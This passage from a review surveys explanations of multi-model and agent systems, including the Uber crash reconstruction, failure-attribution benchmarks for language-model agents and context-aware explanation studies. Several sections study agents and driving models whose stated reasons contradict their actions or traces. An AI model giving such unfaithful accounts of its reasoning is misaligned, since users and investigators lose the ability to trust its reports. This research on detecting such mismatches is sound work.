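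The method also misses the conflict that would puzzle the patient. A fourth model gives a 0.2 probability that she is at high risk of brain disease if she has a brain abnormality. Alzheimer's is a brain disease, so if everyone who has it counts as high risk, that probability should be at least 0.6, and no solution could satisfy both models. The method finds no contradiction because nothing in its statements links "Alzheimer's" to "high risk of brain disease". Its common vocabulary contains only what the models pass to each other.

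Hong and Fan treat two statements as independent unless one feeds into the other, directly or through other models. This assumption removes the risk model entirely from the explanation of the diagnosis. They make it to save computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each statement. But the diagnosis and the risk estimate both depend on the scan, so they are unlikely to be independent.

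Hong and Fan did not test the method on real models or with users. They also seem to misread one of their own results. They tell an imaginary patient, John, that he has a 0.07 probability of Alzheimer's together with a brain abnormality and normal cognition, but their equations give 0.19.

### The last six seconds of a crash

Disagreement can also arise within one system from moment to moment. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

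The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. From then on, the labels came from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
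| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from the usual goal of that type of object, such as following a lane. Whenever an object's label changed, the system ignored its past positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the system discarded the evidence of her movement each time it relabelled her. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

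Because the system had lost the history, it did not predict her path correctly in time to stop. It could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the impact would have been just early enough, but at that moment the system predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

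The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause needless hard braking. After the delay, the system still could not avoid the crash within its limits, and it was not designed to brake hard just to soften a collision. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

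Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved her, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the crash in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

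The operator had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

A feature attribution for the perception model's output 2.6 seconds before the impact might have shown that the shape of the wheels led to the label "bicycle". This explanation could be faithful to the model, and the label was reasonable, since the woman was pushing a bicycle. But it would leave out the discarded history, the delayed braking, the disabled Volvo system and the operator's phone. From this explanation alone, her family would learn that the car had confused her with a bicycle, and might conclude that a better camera would have saved her.

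### A layer that checks the components' reasons

*Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) outlines a design meant to catch such failures. Each component gives reasons for its output in a shared symbolic language, and a higher layer checks these reasons against each other. The summary distinguishes these internal explanations from the system-wide explanation built from them for a person. A doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020), gives the details, and a conference paper, *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), covers the same architecture.

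The first step translates each component's output into short statements, such as "object, size, large". A monitor then checks whether the output is reasonable by comparing the statements with rules and everyday facts. Finally, a program called the synthesizer resolves conflicts using a ranked list of priorities. In a simulation based on the Uber crash, the monitors produced these results.

| Component | What its output described | Judgement | Recommendation |
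|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | A vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in one place | Unreasonable | Discount it |
| Lidar | A large moving object | Reasonable | Avoid the object |
| Brakes, steering and power | Fast, steady travel straight ahead | Reasonable | Proceed |

One of the synthesizer's rules defines a threat as an object that is large, moving and near. The lidar output met that definition, so the synthesizer discounted the vision output and recommended slowing down and veering. Its explanation was that the car was going too fast to stop suddenly, that the vision system was inconsistent, and that the lidar output was a strong reason to avoid the object. The explanation drew on all three components, so no single monitor could have produced it.

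The simulation is weaker evidence than it seems. Gilpin relied on the preliminary crash report and entered the shifting labels by hand as the output of the vision system. According to the final NTSB report, the shifting labels came from lidar, which the simulation treats as reliable. The real car's lidar kept detecting something, so the synthesizer might still have worked if it had received the detections separately from the labels.

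Gilpin's list of priorities consists of passenger safety, passengers' sense of safety, passenger comfort and efficiency. Pedestrians are not on the list, and the thesis implements only passenger safety. The synthesizer recommended avoiding the woman because a large moving object could endanger the people in the car. The same rule might overlook a small child.

Gilpin ran a larger test on nuScenes, a public collection of sensor recordings from real drives. Gilpin gave about half of the 18,538 labelled objects a wrong label or a different size, and the system then had to identify the errors.

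| How the system handled conflicts | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported every component's errors | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always preferred one component | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Used the safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Cross-checking helped, but one of the recorded moments contains 69 labelled objects, and a system that is right 93.5% of the time would misjudge four or five of them. The errors were also random, whereas those in Tempe resulted from the design of the system there.

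Gilpin also asked 100 people recruited online to rate 40 explanations, which they found fairly convincing (3.94 out of 5 on average). Each explanation came from a single monitor, so the ratings don't cover the synthesizer. The ratings also measure plausibility, not faithfulness. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review of the field, notes that nobody has tested with users whether the system-wide explanations are useful in practice.

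Components that share a common language can still reach unreasonable conclusions. In a separate test, the monitor misjudged 18 of 100 descriptions of scenes, 14 of them because of faulty entries in ConceptNet, its database of everyday facts. It accepted a hamburger crossing the street as reasonable because the database listed a hamburger as a food and food as an animal. If several components rely on the same database, an error like this could lead them all to the same false conclusion.

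Engineers who only need to find the faulty component may not need an explanation in words. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) represents the parts of a car's perception system and their possible faults as a graph. In simulated tests on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, its monitors identified faults more accurately than the baseline methods and ran in milliseconds.

### Components that read one another's explanations

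In Gilpin's design, a higher layer compares the reasons. *On Explanations for Hybrid Artificial Intelligence* (Nolle, Stahl and El-Mihoub, 2023) proposes a blackboard system instead, modelled on a group of experts solving a problem around a board. Each component reads from a shared database and adds its results, while a scheduler controls access. Part of the database holds the components' explanations, which other components can read. A separate program combines these explanations into one for the user.

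The benefit is clearest for the applicant whose credit file contains the previous tenant's debts. Suppose the fraud firm's explanation is that he moved to his address in March, and the credit firm's is that he left bills there unpaid in January. Each is reasonable on its own, but together they suggest that the debts belong to someone else. If the credit firm's system could read the fraud firm's explanation, it could check the file before the bank refused him. Gilpin's synthesizer could do the same with a suitable rule, because both explanations concern the same address.

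The firms' systems could detect the contradiction only if they used words in the same way. If "March" is the date he moved in for one firm and the date it last updated its records for the other, the comparison is worthless. Nolle and colleagues therefore require an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them, for each application. The ontologies of components from different fields would have to be matched. That is a lot to ask of competing firms, which would also have to share an applicant's personal details.

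Nolle and colleagues described their system before they had finished building it, and they planned to use it first to schedule weed harvesting on lakes. They leave open how to combine explanations into something meaningful to a user, and where to put the explanation of a model that runs inside another, perhaps many times for a single decision. They also don't say what the user should see if the explanations still conflict.

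### Which disagreements are worth mentioning?

Reporting every conflict would produce many false alarms. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests whether a driving model's stated reasoning matches the path it plans. In 100 cases with reliable human labels, the reasoning did not match the path in 7 of the 9 unsafe cases and 19 of the 91 safe ones. A passenger warned of every mismatch would get 26 warnings, 19 of them needless, and no warning about the other two unsafe paths. These mismatches are within one model, so the proportions may differ for separate components.

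Some apparent conflicts also disappear with more information. In one case, a monitor that received the path only from the car's point of view reported a mismatch. A second monitor, which also received the path's position relative to the lanes, correctly reported none.

Wrong explanations also do harm. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) studied how people react to errors in a self-driving car's explanations and found that the errors did more damage when they were severe or potentially harmful. That is a reason to be careful with a synthesizer that turns a conflict between components into one confident sentence.

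A passenger can do little if told a second before a crash that two sensors disagree, so the system has to resolve the conflict and keep a record of it for investigators. The patient and the loan applicant have more time to act. The patient could ask for another test if the range crosses her doctor's threshold, and the applicant could dispute the debts if he saw the two dates side by side.

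## How are systems of language-model agents and tools explained?

The models in the earlier loan examples always ran in the same order, so one diagram described every decision. Suppose the bank now uses three language-model agents. A planner hands out tasks and writes the decision, a records agent looks up files, and an affordability agent uses a calculator. The agents refuse a loan to the man whose address brings up the previous tenant's debts. Here is an invented trace of that run.

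| Step | Agent | What the trace records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the applicant's credit file |
| 2 | Records | Searches by address, finds two files and passes on the first, which is the previous tenant's |
| 3 | Affordability | Enters the debts from that file into the calculator, which returns "not affordable" |
| 4 | Planner | Requests a fraud score, which is low |
| 5 | Planner | Refuses the application because of "high existing debts" |

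If the records agent had searched by date of birth, the later steps would have been different. The bank could still treat the agents as one function, but its output would be partly random, and the agents might approve the same application an hour later through different steps. Running the agents many times would show how often his address leads to a refusal, but somebody has to explain the trace to show what happened in the run that refused him.

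Roth and colleagues want such an explanation to cover which tools the system used, how it used them, and how their results influenced what it did next. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, give three reasons why explanations of the components are not enough. The explanations take forms that can't be compared, such as highlighted pixels for one component and a log of actions for another. Errors can surface many steps after they occur. And a busy system handles many requests at once, so an investigator first has to find the records for the request that failed.

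The last problem looks the easiest, since a system can label each record with the request it belongs to. The delay is harder to deal with. In the man's run, the mistake happens at step 2 and the refusal at step 5, where a model-level explanation would correctly point to the debts. Zhu and colleagues argue their case without an experiment. They propose judging system-level explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures.

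### Traces scored by a language model

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) first tested single models that sort job advertisements into IT jobs and others. They altered the inputs slightly and checked whether the attributions still ranked the features in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for a simple weighted-sum model and 0.61 for a small neural network.

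They then recorded one agent on 50 airline customer-service tasks and another on 33 web-research tasks. GPT-5 read each trace, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and marked which of six faults it contained. One fault was inconsistent state tracking, such as working from a constraint that no longer applies. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 found this fault in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones.

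These percentages fit 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but this is weak evidence because the researchers checked six faults on each of two sets of tasks. The pattern disappeared on the web tasks, where the fault occurred in 45% of failed runs and in one of the only two successful ones.

Chaduvula and colleagues write that inconsistent state tracking "reduces success probability by 49%". Airline runs succeeded 73.5% of the time without the fault and 37.5% with it, a drop of about half, but this doesn't show that the fault caused the failures. A complicated booking takes more steps, which gives the agent more chances both to lose track and to fail for other reasons. Incorrect use of tools was more common in successful airline runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), although misusing tools is unlikely to help an agent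 succeed. The researchers acknowledge that their method mainly supports conclusions about correlation.

The experiment also depends on GPT-5's judgement, which the researchers did not compare with people's. GPT-5 marked poor error recovery in 68% of the successful airline runs, so the same mark in a failed run is weak evidence of why it failed. Model judges may do better when they can run their own checks. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a language model that could run code and tests sorted failed programming runs by type of cause. Its agreement with human labels was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.93 between the human annotators. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's own failures to a faulty task.

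For comparison with feature attribution, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a model to predict a run's success from GPT-5's six yes-or-no marks and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked the faults sensibly across all runs but could not show where a particular run had gone wrong. No method could have done so from those inputs, because the marks contain no information about individual steps. The result is therefore a good reason not to summarise a trace before explaining it, but a weak test of SHAP.

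Their practical proposal is a "minimal explanation packet", which combines an explanation with the evidence behind it and some check of its reliability. For the refused man, it could show that the debts came from the file chosen at step 2, along with the search that found two files and the result of rerunning the later steps with the other file. That result would help him most, because it would show whether the mistake affected the decision.

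### Which agent, and which step?

Failure attribution tries to identify the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known benchmark, Who&When, which has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts labelled each run with its decisive error, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The best method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

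Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model first map which steps used the results of earlier steps. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and where it went, and picks the decisive one. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compared two rankings at step 16, and the answer given at step 19 was five shared films instead of the correct six. The table contained the missing film, so the error was in the comparison at step 16, not in the search. Removing the links between steps while keeping the same list of suspicious steps lowered accuracy in identifying the right step from 52.7% to 40.2%.

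EMFA, from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), also traces errors through the run and looks separately for loops in which agents keep repeating a failed attempt. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to recognise decisive steps from a language model's internal activity. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked recent models directly what caused the failure. One part of the benchmark contains short runs from automatically generated systems (about 9 steps on average), and the other contains longer runs from a hand-crafted system (about 29 steps).

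| Method | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method in 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DeFA, using GLM-5.2 | Both parts | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | Short | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | Long | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| ReCast | Short | Not reported | 45.4% |
| ReCast | Long | Not reported | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | Short | 65.1% | 52.4% |
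| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | Long | 78.6% | 39.3% |

Claude Opus 5 had the best score for agents on the long runs, 82.1%. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for these runs are consistent with a sample of only 28, so a single run changes a score by 3.6 points and small differences in the table mean little. The table also doesn't show whether higher scores come from better methods or better models. Deng and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of the method because they used one model, GLM-5.2, throughout. It found the right step in 17.9% of runs when it read the whole trace and answered at once, and in 52.7% with their method.

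Long runs remain difficult. DeFA found the right step in only 17.2% of the runs with 33 to 130 steps, and Guo's worst-case bound for retrieval pipelines gets worse with every stage. The written trace may also lack the evidence needed to explain a failure. *Fine-MFA* (2026) collected 270 real failures of agents that operate computers or act in simulated physical environments, and classed 145 as needing images as well as text to explain.

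If a different firm ran each of the bank's agents, the man would only need to know the right agent to know which firm to contact. A method that identifies the right agent with 72% accuracy would send him to the wrong firm 28% of the time.

### Errors planted on purpose

The labels in Who&When are expert opinions about what would have happened if a step had been different. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, get more reliable labels by creating the errors themselves. They take a successful run, replay its first steps exactly, insert an error and let the run continue. The benchmark consists of 12,326 runs that failed after such an insertion. Since the original run succeeded from the same point, the inserted error probably caused the failure.

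An error in a failed run isn't always the cause of the failure, because agents behave partly at random. If an agent would have failed 30% of the time from that point even without the error, some of the failures had nothing to do with it. Continuing each run several times from that point, with and without the error, would show how often this happens.

Methods score far higher on these runs than on natural failures. DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of a sample of 300, and ReCast in 91.4% after training on other runs from the benchmark. Part of the difference is that the right step is easier to guess. Jin and colleagues report that a random guess is right 25.7% of the time on *Who&When Pro*, compared with 16.4% on the short Who&When runs and 5.8% on the long ones. They also used different training data for Who&When, so their figures don't show whether a method trained on planted errors would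 find natural ones.

A planted error may also leave a mark that natural errors lack. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, set five tests for planted errors:

- The error matches a documented kind of fault.
- A simple rule based on how the data were made can't find it.
- Altered and unaltered runs look alike overall.
- The labels don't depend on any detection method.
- People confirm that it is a real fault.

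Their own data did not pass the tests. In one set, they had changed the recorded links between steps, and a rule that looked for impossible links found every planted error without taking the task into account. They did not run the tests on *Who&When Pro*, which they left out of their benchmark partly because its documentation doesn't identify which runs share a source. Many of its 12,326 failures could come from the same successful run, in which case they would provide less evidence than their number suggests.

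Even a perfectly planted error tests only failures with a clear starting point, such as the man's refusal. Other runs go wrong gradually, through several small misjudgements that no experimenter inserted.

### Restarting the agent

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure what a failed run lost at each step. They restore the agent's surroundings to the state after step t, let the agent continue many times, and count how often it succeeds. This success rate is the prefix value V(hₜ), where hₜ is the history up to step t. The drop at a step, and its share of the responsibility, are

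Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ) and ρₜ = Δₜ / V(h₀).

The refused man's run succeeds if it approves him, which is the correct decision. Suppose the bank restarts the run after each step and gets these invented results.

| Point in the run | Chance of the correct decision | Drop | Share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | | |
| After step 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
| After step 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 62.5% |
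| After step 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 25% |
| After step 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| After step 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 12.5% |

The shares always add up to 100% for a failed run, because the drops add up to the starting value. Step 2, where the wrong file was chosen, gets most of the responsibility. Step 3 gets a quarter, because the affordability agent sometimes notices that the name on a file is wrong but didn't in this run. A benchmark label would list only step 2 as the cause of the failure.

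Shen and colleagues applied the method to a coding agent. They restarted 47 failed runs a total of 15,576 times and asked four language models, including GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the steps the models named, the agent's chance of success did not drop. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all three times for 19 of 20 runs, but it also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator found a mistake in at most one of those ten, but did little better than the models at locating the largest drop, naming the right step in 2 of 30 failed runs.

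This casts doubt on benchmarks that rely on judgement, though the measurements are less exact than they look. The researchers usually restarted the agent about 16 times on each side of a named step, so a real drop of 0.1 could easily have been missed. They confirmed both ends of the largest drop with at least 32 restarts in only 13 of the 47 runs. The results also come from a single agent writing code, not from several agents working together. Still, restarting the agent at the point indicated by the measured values raised its expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting it where a model had identified a mistake brought no gain.

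The method has a more serious weakness for someone in the man's position, because it compares a step with what the same agent usually does. If the records agent always searches by address and always takes the first file, his chance of the correct decision is 0 from the start. It cannot drop at step 2, so the method finds nothing to explain. Shen and colleagues exclude such tasks as "doomed", and their agent failed 28 of 150 tasks in all eight attempts. To expose a fault that affects every run, the bank would have to correct the agent's choice and compare the results.

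Restarting also requires recreating the earlier environment exactly. Shen and colleagues managed this for 70 of 94 coding runs in sealed environments. A bank that had not saved every answer its agents received would find this harder, because the credit file may have changed since the refusal.

### Sharing credit among agents

Shapley values could in principle divide credit for a result among the agents instead of among the inputs. The bank would run every combination of agents and average how much each agent adds. Zhu and colleagues object that most combinations make no sense when each component needs the others. For example, a planner can't assess affordability without records.

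The calculation is still possible if a combination of agents that produces no decision counts as 0. Suppose the three agents reach a decision only when all of them are present. The last agent to join then adds 1, and the others add 0. Each agent is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets ⅓. These values are correct, but they don't help the man, because they would be the same if the records agent had picked the right file.

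Real agents complicate this further by adapting when one of them is removed. If the bank removes the records agent, the planner may ask the applicant to upload a bank statement, and the remaining agents may approve him. That approval comes from a different workflow, which might have its own mistakes. The Shapley value for the records agent would then mix its contribution to the original run with the planner's ability to work without it. Asking the planner to follow the original workflow wouldn't help, because that workflow needs a file that no agent has fetched.

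It makes more sense to keep every agent and correct its output, as Nushi and colleagues did with the image-captioning system. Suppose the man's run would have ended in approval if the records agent had passed on the right file, or if the affordability agent had rejected the wrong one. Correcting either is enough, so each gets 0.5 and the planner gets 0. The benchmarks would count only the records agent's error, because their convention for getting one answer per run is to pick the earliest step whose correction would have rescued it. A bank that wants to fix the system should know about both possible corrections, especially if the name check is easier to add.

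This approach requires someone to decide what each agent's correct output would have been, which is simple for a credit file and much harder for a plan. The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations, so explaining one refusal would take more than 20,000 runs if each combination were run 20 times to average out chance.

### The agent's own reason

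The planner's stated reason for refusing the man was "high existing debts". This matches the trace, since the planner had received a file with high debts, but it leaves out that the file belonged to someone else. An agent can also state something the trace contradicts. If the planner had written that it compared the names on the file and the application, a reader could search the trace and find no such comparison. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend routinely checking for such contradictions by linking each stated intention to the action that followed and pointing out any mismatch.

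The earlier studies of a driving model and of citations suggest that mismatches are common enough to justify the effort. Asking the agent for more detail may give different people different explanations. Zhu and colleagues point out that when a person questions a model over several turns, the explanation depends on which questions they ask.

Zheng and colleagues asked seven small language models which step of a failed run was decisive, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to pick the step from each model's internal activity. For Qwen 7B on the short Who&When runs, the probe was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best way of asking the model. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' internal activity contains information about the failure that is missing from their answers.

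However, the probe learned from labelled examples and the questioned models did not, so it may have picked up general features of labelled steps, such as where they tend to occur. A second experiment gives the conclusion more support. Zheng and colleagues identified the parts of each model that attended most to the decisive step and strengthened their influence on the answer, which raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2%. They also used labelled runs to find those parts, and they could not examine the internals of the largest commercial models. The experiment tested models' answers about other agents' runs, so it is only indirect evidence about their explanations of their own decisions.

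The trace records that the planner read both the debts and the fraud score before refusing the man, but not which of them led to the refusal. The bank could find out by running step 5 again several times with lower debts and the same fraud score. If the planner then approved him in nearly every repeat, its stated reason would be faithful to that step.

He would still need to know where the debts came from. The bank can't send him the trace because it contains another person's credit file, but it could tell him that the debts come from a file opened at his address before he moved in.

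## What makes an explanation of a multi-model system context-aware, and does it help end users?

Telling the refused man that the debts date from before he moved in gives him something to check, unlike the explanation "high existing debts". Researchers call explanations that include such details context-aware, but they use "context" to mean different things: the business process around the models (roughly the sense in SMACE's name), the question a person asks, or the needs that determine which explanation method suits that person.

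In this invented example, a woman with a credit score of 580 applies for £25,000. The bank's rules send most applications to one model, but send those for more than £20,000 to a second model if the credit score is below 600. The second model refuses her.

| Kind of context | Explanation without it | Explanation with it |
|---|---|---|
| The process | The second model reviewed your application. | The second model reviewed your application because you asked for more than £20,000 with a credit score below 600. |
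| Her question, "Would you lend me less?" | Your credit score counted for −0.5 and the loan amount for −0.3. | Yes, the bank would have lent you £20,000. |
| Her needs, if she suspects an error in her records | The bank would have lent you £20,000. | The credit firm lowered your score because of a missed payment in March. |

The same sentence about £20,000 is a good answer in one row and a poor one in another.

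### The process around the models

The process row adapts an example from *AI Trust in business processes* (Jan, Ishakian and Muthusamy, 2020), in which a model predicts from the steps of a loan application whether the lender will approve it. LIME attributed one rejection to the step that sent the application to a skilled agent. But the lender sends large requests from people with low credit scores to skilled agents, so many of LIME's altered copies of the application, such as a large, risky one that skips this step, could never occur. When Jan and colleagues limited LIME to copies that the process allows, it attributed the rejection to the low credit score.

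The same limit would prevent the error about the new device in the earlier example with two flags. The fraud flag is never raised without the credit flag, so only three of the four combinations can occur. If LIME fits its weighted sum to all four, counting them equally, each flag gets a weight of 0.5. Fitting it to only the three possible combinations gives the correct weights, 1 for the credit flag and 0 for the fraud flag. The bank could identify the combination to leave out because it would never have received it.

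Process-aware explanations can also be incomplete. Suppose the second model in the woman's case is stricter than the first and refuses people whom the first would approve. Her route through the system is then part of the reason for the decision, and an explanation that replaces it with her credit score leaves that out. The bank could check by running the first model on her original application. Jan and colleagues' method may also not explain the lender's actual decisions. Their model predicts those decisions from past records, and an accurate prediction can be based on different factors from the decision itself.

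*Extending LIME for Business Process Automation* tested the idea on 10,000 simulated loan applications with two features, credit and risk, that nearly always moved in opposite directions. The model's output was always correct for realistic applications and random for unrealistic ones. The correct weight for each feature was either 1 or −1. With 1,000 altered copies, ordinary LIME's weights were off by an average of 0.95 for credit and 0.99 for risk, compared with 0.76 and 0.78 for the process-aware version.

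An explanation that gave both features a weight of 0 would have been off by exactly 1. Against that baseline, ordinary LIME was almost useless and the process-aware version was only somewhat better. The random guessing was a deliberate worst case, and the errors varied so much over 100 trials that part of the improvement could be chance. The method also requires knowing which combinations of features are realistic, which is harder when the features come from different firms.

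### Adding the situation, and asking people about it

*How well can a large language model explain business processes* (Fahland, Fournier and colleagues, 2024) extends this work. It aims for "situation-aware" explanations, which give the real chain of causes and account for circumstances that affected the process but are missing from its usual description. The software uses a process's records to produce three views of it: the order of the steps, which steps' timing affects which others, and how important each feature is. GPT-4 then turns these views into a short answer to a user's question.

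The causal view matters because the order of steps alone can mislead. In one of their examples, officials who find a dangerously parked car submit an extended fine and call a tow truck. The truck always arrives after they have submitted the fine, so in the records the fine seems to lead to the truck's arrival. The causal analysis found no such dependence, so an explanation of slow fines shouldn't attribute a delay in one step to the other.

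Fahland and colleagues tested the explanations on 49 graduate students, IBM researchers and Reddit users, and analysed 47 of the responses. Participants read GPT-4's answers to three questions about delays and rated them from 1 to 7 on fidelity (whether an answer seemed complete, truthful and clear about causes) and interpretability (whether it was clear, compact and easy to follow). For each question, one group saw an answer that GPT-4 wrote with an extra view of the process.

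| Question | Extra view | Fidelity without and with it | Interpretability without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why are pizzas late? | Order of steps | 3.86, 4.44 | 4.16, 3.98 |
| Why do parking fines take so long? | Causes | 3.23, 3.71 | 3.63, 2.56 |
| Why are loan offers slow? | Causes | 3.62, 4.05 | 3.25, 3.31 |

Fahland and colleagues conclude that extra knowledge makes explanations seem more faithful but harder to understand, though the evidence is thin. Only one of the six differences, the drop in interpretability for parking fines, was statistically significant on its own. They report that all six became significant after adjusting for participants' trust and curiosity, but the test they cite shows only that the extra view, trust and curiosity together were related to the ratings. Trust alone had a strong effect in all three cases.

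Even the one clear difference is uncertain, because the paper gives opposite descriptions of the two parking-fine groups in different places. The figures above follow the description that fits the paper's conclusion. If the other description is right, the view of causes made the explanations much easier to understand but made them seem less faithful.

The study has further limits as evidence about loan applicants. The loan question was about slow offers, not refusals. Participants also saw a correct explanation written by the researchers, which a refused applicant wouldn't have for comparison. They reported only their impressions, so the study didn't test whether anyone could act on the explanations.

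### The question the person asks

Different people ask different questions about the same decision. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) contrasts what a customer and a loan officer need from an explanation. The thesis describes the Explanation Ontology, a formal catalogue of 15 explanation types that records which questions each type answers and which methods can produce it.

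*MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses this catalogue in three stages. Suppose someone asks why a 60-year-old woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 28 is more likely to have diabetes. The "decompose" stage turns the question into a formal query about age and BMI and classes it as contrastive, meaning a question about why the model gave one result instead of another. The "delegate" stage looks up a suitable method, in this case SHAP, and runs it. For a question about what would happen with different values, it would run a counterfactual method instead. In the "synthesis" stage, a language model writes the answer.

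Mistakes can enter at each stage. A fine-tuned Llama 3 produced the formal queries with an F1 score of 59% (F1 penalises both missing and unnecessary parts). The final texts scored only 25% for faithfulness to the outputs they were supposed to summarise. The abstract's figure of "70% faithfulness" refers to the SHAP attributions before the language model wrote about them.

One example in the paper shows how an answer can fail to fit the question. The question was about a 55-year-old man with a BMI of 18, but all the data came from women. No record matched him, so the answer gave averages for people with a mean age of 68 and a mean BMI of 29, followed by two general rules about BMI.

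Chari and colleagues asked 20 students and researchers who work with AI to rate the explanations. Most wanted to know more about what the AI had done, but only 33% gave a neutral or positive rating for how well MetaExplainer worked, and the same share did so for using it to make decisions. The percentages fit 15 respondents better than 20, so 33% probably means five people.

The program also explains only one model at a time. Its five types of explanation would cover the woman's question about a smaller loan, but not whom to ask about a mistake, which lay people wanted to know in the interviews by Schmude and colleagues. Answering that would require a method that reads the records passed between the bank and its suppliers. This looks possible, since the design lets developers add methods.

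### Choosing an explainer for the person

Several explanation methods can often answer the same question. *Clash of the Explainers* (Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou, 2023) proposes choosing between them by formal argument. A program collects reasons for and against each method, along with rules about which reasons are stronger, and keeps the conclusions that withstand the opposing reasons.

In an example from Methnani and colleagues, a house seller wants to know why an estate agency's model gave a lower price than expected. The agency can use LIME or a counterfactual method. It prefers short explanations, but gives more weight to low computing needs and the most weight to whether the customer can trust the method. LIME needs little computing, but other researchers have shown that a dishonest firm can manipulate it to hide bias. Methnani and colleagues conclude that the agency should use the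 counterfactual method, which might show the seller that another balcony would have brought the expected price.

Yet the rules and facts they print lead to the opposite choice. Both methods give short explanations, which counts in favour of each. The counterfactual method is expensive, and the rule against expensive methods outranks the one for short explanations. It could be chosen only if there were evidence that it is trustworthy, and the facts include none. The facts list LIME as untrustworthy, but no rule forbids untrustworthy methods, so LIME is chosen.

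The agency could fix this by adding the missing rule and a fact about counterfactuals. In a way, the mistake supports the proposal, since readers can find it only because the rules are written out. If a bank chose its explanation method informally, readers would have no written rules to check.

Written rules would also show whose preferences counted. The same list includes the agency's wish to save money and the seller's wish for a trustworthy explanation, and a bank could likewise prefer explanations that reveal little. Methnani and colleagues assume that the program already has an accurate description of the person's knowledge and aims. They leave building a working version and testing it with users to future work.

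### Meta's system cards

Meta has published explanations of multi-model systems for the general public since 2022. Developers already used model cards, short documents about a single model. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argues that model cards can't fully explain a system, because the same image classifier may help flag harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another. Meta's prototype system card covered the models that rank posts in an Instagram feed. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) describes a system card as an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how the system uses data.

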